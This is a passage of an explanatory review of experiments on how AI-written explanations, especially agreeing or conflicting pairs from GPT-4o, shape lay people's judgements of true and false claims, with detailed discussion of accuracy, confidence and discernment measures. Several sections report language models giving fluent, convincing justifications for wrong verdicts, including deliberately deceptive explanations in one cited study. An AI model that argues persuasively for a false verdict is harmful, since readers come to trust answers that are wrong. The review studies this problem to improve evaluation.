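# How aligned and misaligned AI explanations affect lay people's judgements of misinformation

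## What AI explanations of claims say, and the two senses of "aligned"

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the people who spread it know it is false. Fact-checking organisations investigate some of it. Many people now ask a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, whether a claim is true or false, and it often gives a few sentences of reasons with its answer. Researchers who study how people use computers have begun to test whether those reasons help ordinary readers judge claims correctly.

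On the social network X, users reply to posts by asking Grok, its AI assistant, "is this true?" For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those matching their search terms. Grok gave a plain true or false for nearly four in five of the posts it answered about. Only 30.4% of its answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence, so most people who asked had little besides Grok's wording by which to judge the answer.

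### Verdicts and explanations

A verdict is a judgement, by a person or an AI system, that a claim is true or false. An explanation is a text that argues for a verdict. Engineers treat producing the two as separate tasks. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a paper on generating fact-checking articles, automated fact-checking concentrated on predicting verdicts and only later extended to writing short justifications. Either can be given without the other, so an experimenter can show people an explanation without a verdict.

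*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that shows the difference. One of the headlines it used was false: "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2". Some participants saw only a verdict, "This is FALSE" or "This is TRUE", while others saw a verdict with reasons. The reason for "false" was that Planned Parenthood, by its own account, had not mentioned any such event. The reason for "true" was that the organisation had announced a national bus tour for an abortion campaign, with a stop in Raleigh.

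The first explanation is correct, meaning it argues for the verdict the claim deserves. The second is wrong because it argues for the opposite verdict. These labels concern only the verdict, so a correct explanation may still give poor reasons, and a wrong one may contain true statements. For example, every detail about the bus tour could be accurate without anyone having announced an "Abort-a-Palooza".

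Danry and colleagues produced their wrong explanations deliberately, by having an older language model, GPT-3, complete "This is TRUE because..." after a false headline. Outside the laboratory, wrong explanations can arise without anyone intending them, since a model can justify a wrong verdict in the same even tone it uses for a right one. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this in an experiment where the explanations matched the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong.

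The models of 2025 often gave wrong verdicts. DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 of them on more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had already checked. Standard models did poorly, and web search helped only moderately. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries produced large improvements. Newer models may well do better, but they can still argue fluently for a wrong verdict.

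An explanation also doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one model write arguments for answers that a different model had produced. They found that these arguments made people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The problems came from mathematics, physics and chemistry rather than the news.

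### Content explanations and social explanations

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiments on explanations that agree or conflict, comparing two kinds of explanation. A content explanation draws on a claim's wording, tone and structure. A neutral tone or a specific pronoun counts as a sign of truth, while emotional language or the passive voice counts against the claim. A social explanation draws on who made the claim, their record, and the setting in which they made it.

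Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write both kinds of explanation for claims from PolitiFact. For the content explanation, they told the model to judge the claim true or false "exclusively" from linguistic cues and explain why. For the social explanation, they added the speaker's name, job, party and record of accuracy, along with the context of the claim, and again restricted the model to those cues. Each explanation was two or three sentences long. Participants who read them did not see the model's overall verdict, because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of the explanations alone.

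In January 2022, Ron Johnson, a Republican US senator, falsely told a radio host that athletes were "dropping dead on the field" after COVID-19 vaccination. GPT-4o's content explanation described "dropping dead" as sensational and noted the lack of names or comparative data. Its social explanation cited Johnson's party as a possible source of bias on the pandemic and the radio interview as an informal setting where people air opinions. Both explanations are correct because they cast doubt on a false claim.

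The other claim is true. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, told a news conference in March 2020 that "No city in the state can quarantine itself without state approval." The content explanation wrongly casts doubt on this claim. GPT-4o treated the absolute "No" as a hint of oversimplification and objected to a passive voice that supposedly hid who gives approval. The social explanation correctly supports the claim, because a governor should know the state's powers and officials at news conferences have reason to be accurate.

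The content explanation is also wrong about the grammar, since "can quarantine itself" is in the active voice. The model did not apply its cues evenly either. The politician Mitt Romney made a claim about a childcare company that his firm helped to start, and the model counted the sentence's simple subject-verb-object form as support for it. It did not do the same for Cuomo's sentence, which is about as simple.

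The evidence that settles the two claims is of a different kind. For PolitiFact, Schulte (2022), in *Johnson wrong on claim that COVID vaccines are killing athletes*, asked the senator's office and doctors for evidence. The office cited two European footballers who had collapsed, but both were alive and one had not had the vaccine. A cardiologist who worked with the main American sports leagues knew of no vaccine-related heart complication in professional sport. For the quarantine claim, Ramos (2020), in *Cuomo correctly says no quarantine without state approval*, relied on New York's Executive Law, which lets the governor override local orders in an emergency, and on an executive order that Cuomo had issued ten days before he spoke.

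The four AI explanations contain none of this because of how the prompts were designed. Gong and colleagues revised explanations by hand where GPT-4o had gone beyond the permitted cues to mention historical records or a speaker's specific actions. By contrast, the professional fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* (2025) pointed to evidence as the foundation of their verdicts. AI explanations can also cite evidence. Warren and colleagues used a claim that a windmill could never generate the energy that went into building it. The explanation referred readers to a document showing that the claim distorted a quotation, which originally said that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Readers can check this against the document, but they have no comparable way to check whether "No" is a suspicious way to begin a sentence.

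Cues still have some value. Gong and colleagues cite detection systems, built on wording and social context, with reported accuracy above 90%. But a pattern that helps to sort thousands of items can fail on any one of them, and patterns in wording may be less reliable than such figures suggest. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected German and English arguments from people who did or did not believe what they were arguing. The usual linguistic signs of deception had almost no correlation with actual deception. This finding concerns insincerity rather than falsehood, since people can sincerely repeat something untrue. It still undercuts the idea that dishonest text can be recognised from its wording, and there is even less reason to expect a sincere mistake to look suspicious.

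### Aligned with the truth, or with each other

"Aligned" can mean that an explanation agrees with the truth of the claim. In that sense every correct explanation is aligned and every wrong one is misaligned. It can also mean that two explanations of the same claim agree with each other. (Neither has to do with "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

Gong and colleagues use the second sense. They call a pair of explanations "aligned" when they agree (both support the same verdict, right or wrong) and "misaligned" when they conflict (they support opposite verdicts). *Beyond Detection* (2025), a study of an AI debate system, uses "align" the same way, for human and AI explanations that agree. Gong and colleagues also describe a single explanation as aligning with the model's final verdict, which may be wrong.

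Because a claim in these experiments is either true or false, a pair of explanations can stand in only three relations to it.

| The two explanations | Do they agree with each other? | Do they agree with the truth? | What a reader who trusts them concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | Yes ("aligned") | Both do | The right verdict |
| Both wrong | Yes ("aligned") | Neither does | The wrong verdict, with two arguments for it |
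| One correct, one wrong | No ("misaligned") | One does | Nothing definite; the reader must pick one or fall back on other knowledge |

The athletes claim belongs in the first row and the quarantine claim in the third. A small change would move the quarantine claim into the second row. Ramos reports that Cuomo was trying to calm fears about the virus when he spoke. If GPT-4o had based its social explanation on that motive and argued that a governor facing a panic would overstate his control, both explanations would have cast doubt on a true claim. A trusting reader would then have rejected the claim, with no disagreement between the explanations to prompt a second look.

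Suppose a reader always follows the explanations and picks one at random when they conflict. On conflicting pairs, this reader will be right half the time on average, because exactly one explanation in each pair is correct. On agreeing pairs, the reader is right only when the explanations are. Agreement therefore helps this reader only if more than half of the agreeing pairs are correct.

Agreement between two explanations from the same model can be a poor guide to the truth. Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a final verdict on each claim in their collection, taking both of its explanations into account. The verdict was right for 87.22% of the claims with conflicting explanations but only 43.67% of those with agreeing ones. They counted a pair as agreeing when both explanations supported the final verdict, so both explanations must have been wrong in more than half of the agreeing pairs.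 These figures describe the full collection, from which the researchers later drew 24 claims to show to participants, so they do not give the share of correct pairs in the experiments.

The explanations also conflicted often, in 58.04% of pairs, partly because of how they were generated. GPT-4o tended to make its reasoning consistent when it wrote both explanations at once, so Gong and colleagues had it write them separately to obtain conflicts. An ordinary chatbot answer is written all at once, so it may hide a disagreement between cues that separate prompts would reveal.

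Gong and colleagues varied whether the two explanations in a pair agreed, and found that people judged claims more accurately with agreeing explanations than with conflicting ones. The two senses of "aligned" are easy to confuse here because the result can be misread as showing that accurate explanations help and misleading ones do not. It does not show this, since a "misaligned" pair always includes one correct explanation.

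### Who the lay people are

"Lay people" in this research means people who are not professional fact-checkers. They are mostly paid volunteers recruited online, often in the United States. Gong and colleagues recruited 213 US residents through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and another 231 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Danry and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,192 US citizens from Prolific. Warren and colleagues' experiment had 208 participants from six English-speaking countries, also recruited through Prolific.

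These people have no special training in checking claims, but they are used to studies and have a reason to pay attention. Gong and colleagues' Prolific participants each had at least 1,000 earlier submissions on the site and an approval rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a test showing that they had read the explanations; those who saw pairs of explanations had to report whether the two were consistent. The results therefore apply most directly to people who read an explanation through, which someone scrolling past a post may never do.

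## How accuracy, usefulness and scrutiny are measured

In these experiments, participants read claims, usually with AI explanations, and judge whether each claim is true or false. Many also rate how sure they are and how useful they found the explanations, and some researchers record how participants reached their answers. An explanation can improve one measure and leave another unchanged or worse, so saying that explanations "helped" can mean several things.

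### Detection accuracy

Detection accuracy is the share of claims that a person correctly judges true or false. When half the claims are true, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, and so does calling every claim false.

Measured accuracy depends partly on which claims the researchers pick. PolitiFact grades claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and Gong and colleagues used only those graded "True" or "False". They excluded partly true claims to reduce ambiguity, and "Pants on Fire" claims because people might spot them too easily. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to clear-cut claims, and people may do worse on half-truths.

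Accuracy scores also count all errors equally. Someone who is certain that a false claim is true scores the same as someone who is unsure but answers "true", though the certain person is probably more likely to share the claim.

### Confidence-weighted accuracy

Confidence-weighted accuracy rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. Gong and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in each verdict from 1 ("Not confident at all") to 7 ("Very confident"). They combined this rating with whether the verdict was right and scaled the result from 0 to 100, but they do not give the formula. They credit the method to *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), in which 204 people judged the logic of divisive statements.

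As an illustration, a simple formula with the same inputs could give a right answer 100 × (7 + confidence) ÷ 14 points and a wrong answer 100 × (7 − confidence) ÷ 14. A wrong answer would then score 0 at the highest confidence (7) and about 43 at the lowest (1), whereas plain accuracy would score both as 0. A right answer would score about 57 at the lowest confidence and 100 at the highest.

This weighting can give a less accurate person a higher score. Someone who is right about every claim but always has the lowest confidence averages 57, while someone who is right six times in ten and always certain averages 60. An explanation can also raise the average just by making people more confident in their verdicts, as long as they are right more often than wrong.

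Gong and colleagues' published averages do not fit this formula. One of their groups judged 73.68% of claims correctly but averaged 36.84 on the weighted score, although the formula's minimum at that accuracy is about 42. The averages also do not fit a rule that multiplies right answers by confidence and scores errors as zero, because another group's weighted score (69.07) was slightly higher than its plain accuracy (68.84). Without knowing the formula the study used, readers cannot tell how much of a difference in weighted scores comes from confidence, so plain accuracy is the safer figure to compare.

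*Beyond ECE* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI models, weights confidence differently, using the share of a model's total confidence that falls on its correct answers. If a person gives one right answer with confidence 4 and one wrong answer with confidence 7, the share is 36%. It rises to 80% if the wrong answer has confidence 1.

Yao's (2026) master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, uses a Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. A person who calls a false item true with 80% confidence gets 0.64. The same error with 20% confidence gets 0.04, which is better than the 0.16 for a right answer with 60% confidence. This happens because the formula treats 20% confidence in "true" as an 80% belief in "false", but a hesitant participant may only have meant "I'm not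 sure".

### Discernment and the lean towards doubt

Discernment is how well a person tells true claims from false ones, apart from any general tendency to believe or doubt. Suppose two people each judge ten false claims and ten true ones. A labels nine of the false claims correctly but only five of the true ones, while B gets seven of each right. Both have a detection accuracy of 70%, but A calls 14 claims false and B calls 10. If nine in ten claims were true and each person's error rates stayed the same, A's accuracy would fall to 54% and B's would remain 70%.

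Psychologists separate the two components with signal detection theory, which they first developed to study perception. The theory assumes that each claim seems more or less suspicious to a reader, who calls it false once the suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how much more suspicious false claims seem to the reader than true ones. Response bias is where the reader sets the threshold.

The calculation needs two rates. Here the hit rate, H, is the share of false claims that a person calls false, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of true claims that the person calls false. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then:

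sensitivity (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

response bias (c) = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims called false (H) | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| True claims called false (F) | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Detection accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| Response bias | −0.64 | 0 |

A is somewhat better than B at telling true claims from false ones, and also leans strongly towards calling claims false. The minus sign means a lean towards "false" only because a hit here is defined as calling a false claim false. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, negative values mean a lean towards "true".

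These scores are unreliable when each person judges few claims. If A had caught eight false claims instead of nine, A's sensitivity would be 0.84, below B's. A person who catches every false claim has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers must adjust the rate before calculating the scores. Perfect hit rates will be common when each person judges only eight claims, as in Gong and colleagues' first experiment.

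*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses the theory to distinguish three reasons for believing false claims. People may be unable to tell true from false, accept claims too readily, or favour claims that suit their own side. Scores calculated over all claims can miss this favouritism, because someone who accepts every claim that suits their side and rejects every claim that goes against it may show no overall tendency to accept or reject claims.

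Some experiments ask people to rate how believable a claim is instead of calling it true or false. Researchers then often measure discernment by subtracting the average rating of false claims from that of true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that this difference depends heavily on how people use the scale. They modelled people who were equally able to tell true claims from false ones. The difference was 0.997 when these people used the whole seven-point scale and 2.180 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s.

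Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the curve (AUC), which depends on how a person ranks the claims. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%. In their models, differences in how people used the rating scale barely changed the AUC.

The choice between these measures can affect whether an experiment looks like a success. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 749 US adults received one of five briefings before rating claims. Compared with no briefing, the fullest one widened the difference in ratings by 0.23 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .39). The AUC rose from 76% to 80%, which was just statistically significant (p = .047). However, the difference in ratings had been chosen in advance as the main outcome,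 so the AUC result is suggestive at most. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7 under every briefing, so the fullest one had not simply made people doubt everything.

A verdict and a confidence rating together form a scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", so researchers with data like Gong and colleagues' could also calculate an AUC. It would be higher if people were surer when right than when wrong, but being more confident in general would not raise it.

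### Reliance on AI output

Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct output and reject wrong output. Whether more agreement with the AI is good therefore depends on whether the AI is right.

Suppose an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept an AI verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. If the AI is right about 80% of the claims, people's accuracy rises by six points, because they gain eight points on the claims it gets right and lose two on the rest. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy stays the same. In both cases, people are no better at catching the AI's errors. Researchers can see this only if they score the claims the AI gets right separately from those it gets wrong.

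Overall accuracy also depends on how many AI errors the researchers include. Yao chose 25 news items, including ten that the AI would misjudge, to have enough errors to study. Yao therefore warns against treating the overall accuracy as an estimate for ordinary use.

Gong and colleagues report little direct evidence of overreliance. But their averages for agreeing explanations combine cases where both explanations are correct with cases where both are wrong, and overreliance would appear only when both are wrong. When explanations conflict, there is no single output to accept, so researchers can instead count how often people side with the correct explanation.

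### Error verifiability

A recent measure deals directly with whether reasons help people catch an AI's mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this error verifiability. A rater sees a question and an AI's answer, and says whether the answer is correct. A rater also makes this judgement with the AI's justification on view. The researchers sort the AI's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the rater judged it rightly without the justification. Within each group they work out how often raters are right with the justification, and then average the four shares:

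balanced verifiability = (TP + FN + TN + FP) ÷ 4

The rater had accepted or rejected each AI answer without the justification. TP is the share for correct answers the rater had accepted, FN for correct answers the rater had rejected, TN for wrong answers the rater had rejected, and FP for wrong answers the rater had accepted.

The equal weights matter because most AI answers may be correct. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts every answer without reading it is also right 90% of the time. This person's balanced score is 0.5, the same as guessing, because they are right about all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

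Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates check AI answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each student made eight judgements with justifications and eight without, so the gap is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be due to chance.

The main results come from language models used as raters. More accurate AI models tended to score lower on verifiability, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. The raters' judgements agreed only moderately with the students', and the questions came from mathematics and general-knowledge tests. It is not yet known whether lay readers have the same trouble with claims in the news, but researchers could use the verifiability measure in any experiment that shows people an AI verdict with reasons.

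### Answering before and after an explanation

In Gong and colleagues' first experiment, participants who received explanations judged each claim before and after reading them. In the second, participants judged a claim after reading one explanation and again after reading another, without first judging it unaided.

Asking people for an answer before they see an explanation helps to show what the explanation changed, since someone who agrees with a wrong explanation may have held that view already. Yao's 70 participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, about 61% of their final answers matched its verdict, whether they saw only the verdict or also saw the words behind it highlighted. Yao does not attribute all of these matches to the AI, because some participants had already given the same answer. A participant switching from a right answer to the AI's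 wrong one is stronger evidence of harm.

Asking for an answer first can affect the result. People may defend a verdict they have already given, which is partly why Gong and colleagues dropped the first question from their second experiment. Answering twice also gives people another chance to think, so they may change their minds even without an explanation. To allow for this, Yao had participants answer some items twice with no AI help. The comparison group in Gong and colleagues' first experiment answered only once, so answering twice could explain part of any difference between it and the other groups.

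Asking only afterwards avoids these problems and is closer to how people read a chatbot's reply. If researchers assign people to groups at random, they can still compare average accuracy fairly. But they cannot tell whether the explanation corrected a person's answer or the person would have got it right anyway.

### Perceived usefulness

Gong and colleagues measured perceived usefulness in a survey at the end of their first experiment. Participants rated three statements from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Extremely"): that the explanation was helpful for making decisions, that it made the task easier, and that they would feel comfortable using it to help find evidence for or against a claim. The usefulness score is the average of the three ratings. A separate question measured how well participants thought they understood the way the AI judges claims.

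None of these statements is about accuracy. Participants gave their ratings before learning which claims were true, so the experiment had given them no way to know whether a wrong explanation had misled them. A wrong explanation can also make a decision feel as easy as a correct one does. The statement about finding evidence fits these explanations poorly, since they cited none. Each participant rated the explanations only once, after all eight claims, so the scores cannot show whether people preferred the correct ones.

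Perceived usefulness is worth measuring because it may affect whether people choose to use a tool, but it cannot stand in for accuracy. The two sometimes rise together. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people rated an AI's helpfulness at 3.78 when it explained its recommendations and 3.26 when it did not, and 74% of their answers were correct with explanations, compared with 68% without. However, Yao recounts a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that made people think harder reduced overreliance but received worse ratings. People may rate a tool lower because it takes more effort to use, even when that effort prevents mistakes.

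### Scrutiny

Scrutiny is the effort a person spends examining an explanation or looking for evidence. Researchers cannot observe this effort directly, so they infer it from its effects.

Reading time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a long pause may mean careful thought, confusion or an interruption. Two explanations also take longer to read than one, even when people read carelessly. Yao logged the time participants spent on the screen with the AI's advice, but used it only as a secondary check.

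Opening a source is better evidence that someone wanted to check a claim. But a click does not show that the person read or understood the page, and someone who already knows the subject may see no need to click. The measure also requires explanations that cite sources, so it cannot be used with the ones Gong and colleagues tested.

Gong and colleagues calculated the share of claims on which participants changed their verdict. This measure doesn't show whether the changes improved accuracy. For example, someone who judges ten claims, then corrects two wrong answers and changes two right ones to wrong, has changed 40% of their answers but is no more accurate. Yao solves this problem by counting corrections and deteriorations separately. However, neither count includes cases where a person examines an explanation closely and rightly keeps the same answer.

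When people kept their verdict, Gong and colleagues also measured the change in their confidence. They argue that an unchanged verdict does not prove the explanation ineffective, since the explanation may have changed how people think about the claim. That is possible, but an unchanged verdict is not evidence that they thought more deeply.

Written reasons can show what a person considered. In their second experiment, Gong and colleagues asked participants how they had dealt with conflicting explanations, and sorted the replies into themes. People write such reasons after deciding, so they may make their thinking sound more orderly or careful than it was. Asking for reasons may also make people think harder than they otherwise would.

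Researchers can compare groups by counting the reasons participants give. In Guo and colleagues' study, participants with the fullest briefing named one of the persuasion strategies it taught in 4.1% of their comments on false claims, compared with 1.3% for participants with no briefing. Gong and colleagues give no such counts and analysed only how people dealt with conflicting explanations. Their themes show that some people examined conflicting explanations closely, but not that they did so more than they would have with agreeing ones.

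## Experiments in which two explanations agree or conflict

In October 2025, Gong and colleagues published two experiments in the peer-reviewed journal *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* that tested whether it matters if two AI explanations of a claim agree. In the first, five groups of people judged claims about COVID-19, and each group saw one kind of explanation or none. In the second, people read two explanations one after the other, and some of them judged political claims rather than claims about COVID-19.

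### Preparing the claims and explanations

The researchers started with 237 claims that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "False". They included a claim only if another credible source, such as the fact-checkers Snopes and FactCheck.org, supported the rating, or if PolitiFact's own reasoning rested on concrete evidence. Of the COVID-19 claims, 43 were true and 72 were false.

The 61 true and 61 false political claims were chosen at random from LIAR, a collection of 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact. Wang (2017) assembled the collection for training automatic detectors and described it in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*. Most of the statements date from 2007 to 2016, so participants were judging claims from earlier presidencies.

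Gong and colleagues then turned the claims into test material in seven steps:

1. They had GPT-4o write a content explanation of each claim.
2. In a separate request, they had it write a social explanation.
3. They asked it for a final verdict.
4. They repeated this process three times for every claim and kept the claims that received the same final verdict each time. The verdicts were consistent 98.25% of the time.
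5. They sorted the pairs of explanations into agreeing (41.96%) and conflicting (58.04%).
6. They evened out the numbers, so that the pool held as many agreeing pairs as conflicting ones. Among the conflicting pairs, they alternated whether the content or the social explanation matched the final verdict.
7. They drew 24 claims at random, 12 about each topic, with "true" and "false" verdicts equally common, and used the explanations from the first of the three runs.

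The sixth step balanced the explanations using GPT-4o's verdict, which could be wrong, so content and social explanations may not have been correct equally often in the conflicting pairs.

GPT-4o received the speaker's record for the social explanation, and this record could also have hinted at the answer. LIAR lists how many of a speaker's statements PolitiFact had placed in each category below "True", such as 19 "Pants on Fire" and 32 "False" ratings for Mitt Romney. Wang warns that these counts include the statement being checked, so researchers should subtract it before using them to predict a rating. Gong and colleagues do not mention doing so. The extra count makes little difference for someone like Romney, but for a speaker whom PolitiFact had checked only once, it would show that the claim was not fully true.

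Gong and colleagues print four of the 24 claims with their explanations. Two are the claims about athletes and city quarantines described earlier, and the other two are political. One of the political claims is John McCain's statement in a 2008 presidential debate that Barack Obama's health plan called for "mandates and fines for small businesses". *Small businesses exempt from Obama's plan* (Holan, 2008) rated this false because of that exemption. GPT-4o's content explanation was that the claim used broad terms without detail, and its social explanation cited the partisan rhetoric of debates and McCain's uneven record. Both explanations were correct, but neither mentioned the exemption.

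The other political claim, which is true, concerns the childcare company that Romney's firm, Bain Capital, helped to start. PolitiFact records that Romney made the claim at the 2012 Republican convention. Both explanations supported it. The social explanation cited Romney's long association with Bain and the close scrutiny that convention speeches receive. GPT-4o therefore counted a debate against McCain and a party convention in favour of Romney, though both are partisan occasions.

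Three of the four printed claims have agreeing pairs, and all three pairs are correct. Three pairs are too few to show how often agreeing pairs were correct in the experiments, and Gong and colleagues do not report this. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which reports an experiment on used-car prices. They chose cases so that the AI's advice was right 75% of the time both when its two assessments agreed and when they conflicted.

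Participants saw the claim and the speaker's name, with the content explanation in an orange box and the social explanation in a blue one. They did not see GPT-4o's final verdict, but an explanation's wording usually made clear which verdict it supported. People who saw single explanations had to identify that verdict to pass the reading test.

### The first experiment

Gong and colleagues assigned the 213 Prolific participants, aged 22 to 85, to five groups. One group received no explanations, and the others received content explanations, social explanations, agreeing pairs or conflicting pairs. The groups that received pairs saw both explanations at once, one above the other in random order.

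Each person judged eight COVID-19 claims, and people in the four explanation groups judged each one both before and after reading.

It is unclear exactly which claims each group judged. If each of the 12 COVID-19 claims had one pair of explanations, there were too few claims to give one group eight agreeing pairs and another eight conflicting ones. Gong and colleagues do not explain how they made up the shortfall.

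| Explanations shown | People | Detection accuracy | Confidence-weighted accuracy (0–100) | Perceived usefulness (1–7) | Understanding of the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 57.67% | 40.69 | – | – |
| Content only | 40 | 73.06% | 60.14 | 4.39 | 4.00 |
| Social only | 43 | 70.64% | 66.95 | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| Agreeing pair | 41 | 85.06% | 82.84 | 5.74 | 4.66 |
| Conflicting pair | 45 | 60.56% | 44.45 | 4.84 | 3.67 |

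People who saw agreeing explanations judged an average of 6.8 out of eight claims correctly, compared with 4.8 for people who saw conflicting explanations and 4.6 for people who saw none. Scores in the agreeing group were unusually uniform. The published average and standard deviation imply that 33 of the 41 people in that group got seven claims right and the other eight people got six right.

Gong and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test to find out which differences were larger than chance would readily produce. The test ranks everyone's scores and compares the ranks between groups. They chose it because the scores did not meet the assumptions of the more common analysis of variance. They then compared the groups two at a time, correcting for the number of comparisons.

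Agreeing explanations produced significantly higher accuracy than every other condition (p < .001 in each comparison). A content or social explanation alone also improved accuracy significantly compared with no explanation, and the two types did not differ significantly from each other (p = .209). Conflicting explanations were not significantly better than no explanation (p = .241). Confidence-weighted scores showed the same pattern of significant differences.

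People who read two conflicting explanations were also significantly less accurate than people who read only one, by 10 to 12.5 percentage points (p < .001). In their summary, Gong and colleagues say only that conflicting explanations had no notable advantage over a single explanation or no explanation. Their figures support the stronger conclusion that people given a conflicting pair had almost none of the benefit that a single explanation seemed to bring.

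People who saw agreeing explanations again gave the highest usefulness ratings, significantly above all the others. Conflicting explanations came second, at 4.84 on a seven-point scale, ahead of content explanations alone (4.39, p < .001) and social explanations alone (4.55, p = .027), even though people who saw a single explanation judged more claims correctly. These differences in ratings are modest, and each person rated only the kind of explanation they had seen.

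People who saw conflicting explanations found them fairly useful, but this advantage did not extend to how well they felt they understood the AI's judgements. They rated their understanding 3.67, about the same as people who saw social explanations (3.70) and significantly lower than those who saw content explanations (4.00, p = .021). People who saw agreeing explanations again gave the highest ratings.

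Gong and colleagues suspected that people shown conflicting explanations picked the one that supported their first answer and found it useful for that reason. They checked how people revised their answers and found no strong evidence that this happened more with conflicting explanations than with the other kinds.

### The second experiment

The first experiment did not show whether the results would hold for other topics, and it provided little information about the order in which people read the explanations, since both were on the screen at once. For the second experiment, Gong and colleagues recruited 231 participants, aged 24 to 59, from Mechanical Turk instead of Prolific, partly to see whether the results depended on who took part.

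Of these participants, 120 judged COVID-19 claims and 111 judged political ones. Within each topic, one group read the content explanation first, another read the social explanation first, and a control group read none. People in the explanation groups judged each claim after the first explanation and again after the second. The second explanation sometimes agreed with the first and sometimes conflicted with it, so the same people saw both kinds of pairs, whereas in the first experiment different people had seen each kind. The researchers no longer asked about usefulness or understanding.

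| Explanations shown | COVID-19: detection accuracy | COVID-19: confidence-weighted | Politics: detection accuracy | Politics: confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.69% | 28.85 | 56.47% | 48.82 |
| Content first, then agreeing social | 73.68% | 36.84 | 70.24% | 59.19 |
| Content first, then conflicting social | 31.58% | 29.21 | 29.27% | 16.91 |
| Social first, then agreeing content | 68.84% | 69.07 | 77.78% | 67.78 |
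| Social first, then conflicting content | 35.35% | 17.91 | 22.22% | 19.07 |

The control groups had 39 people for COVID-19 and 34 for politics. The groups that read the content explanation first had 38 and 41, and those that read the social explanation first had 43 and 36.

People were again much more accurate with agreeing explanations than with conflicting ones. The gap was 33 to 56 percentage points, depending on the topic and the order, compared with about 25 points in the first experiment. Gong and colleagues tested the gap with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. It was significant for both topics, in accuracy (p < .001) and in confidence-weighted scores. The effect on accuracy was also large. Excluding variation due to the other factors in the analysis, whether the explanations agreed accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy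 for COVID-19 and 59% for politics.

Accuracy with conflicting explanations ranged from 22% to 35%, far lower than in the first experiment. People therefore sided with the wrong explanation in a pair between 65% and 78% of the time. Confusion alone is unlikely to explain this, since guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In the second experiment, people who saw conflicting explanations were also less accurate than people who saw none, by 12 to 16 points for COVID-19 and by 27 to 34 points for politics. In the first experiment, the two groups had done about equally well. The second result suggests that conflicting explanations can do harm, but Gong and colleagues did not test the difference statistically. They left the control groups out of that experiment's analysis and used them only to show how people did without help. They therefore tested their claim that conflicting explanations "do not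 significantly improve detection accuracy" only in the first experiment.

Gong and colleagues also did not test whether agreeing explanations differed from the control groups. People who saw agreeing explanations scored 14 to 26 points above those groups, which fits the first experiment. The researchers did test the difference between agreeing and conflicting pairs. That difference could arise because agreeing explanations help, because conflicting explanations harm, or both, and the averages suggest both.

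The two effects may have roughly cancelled out. Gong and colleagues do not state whether each person judged as many agreeing pairs as conflicting ones. If so, people with explanations were right about 50% to 53% of the time overall, while the control groups were right 48% of the time for COVID-19 and 56% for politics. Seeing both explanations for every claim would then have raised accuracy by a few percentage points for COVID-19 and lowered it by a few for politics.

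### Whether it matters which explanation comes first

The order of the content and social explanations did not significantly affect people's plain accuracy overall, or the gap in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting pairs. The exception was confidence-weighted accuracy for COVID-19 claims, where the gap was much larger when the social explanation came first.

| Gap between agreeing and conflicting pairs, in points | Social explanation first | Content explanation first | Does the gap depend on the order? |
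|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, detection accuracy | 33.49 | 42.10 | Not significantly (p = .382) |
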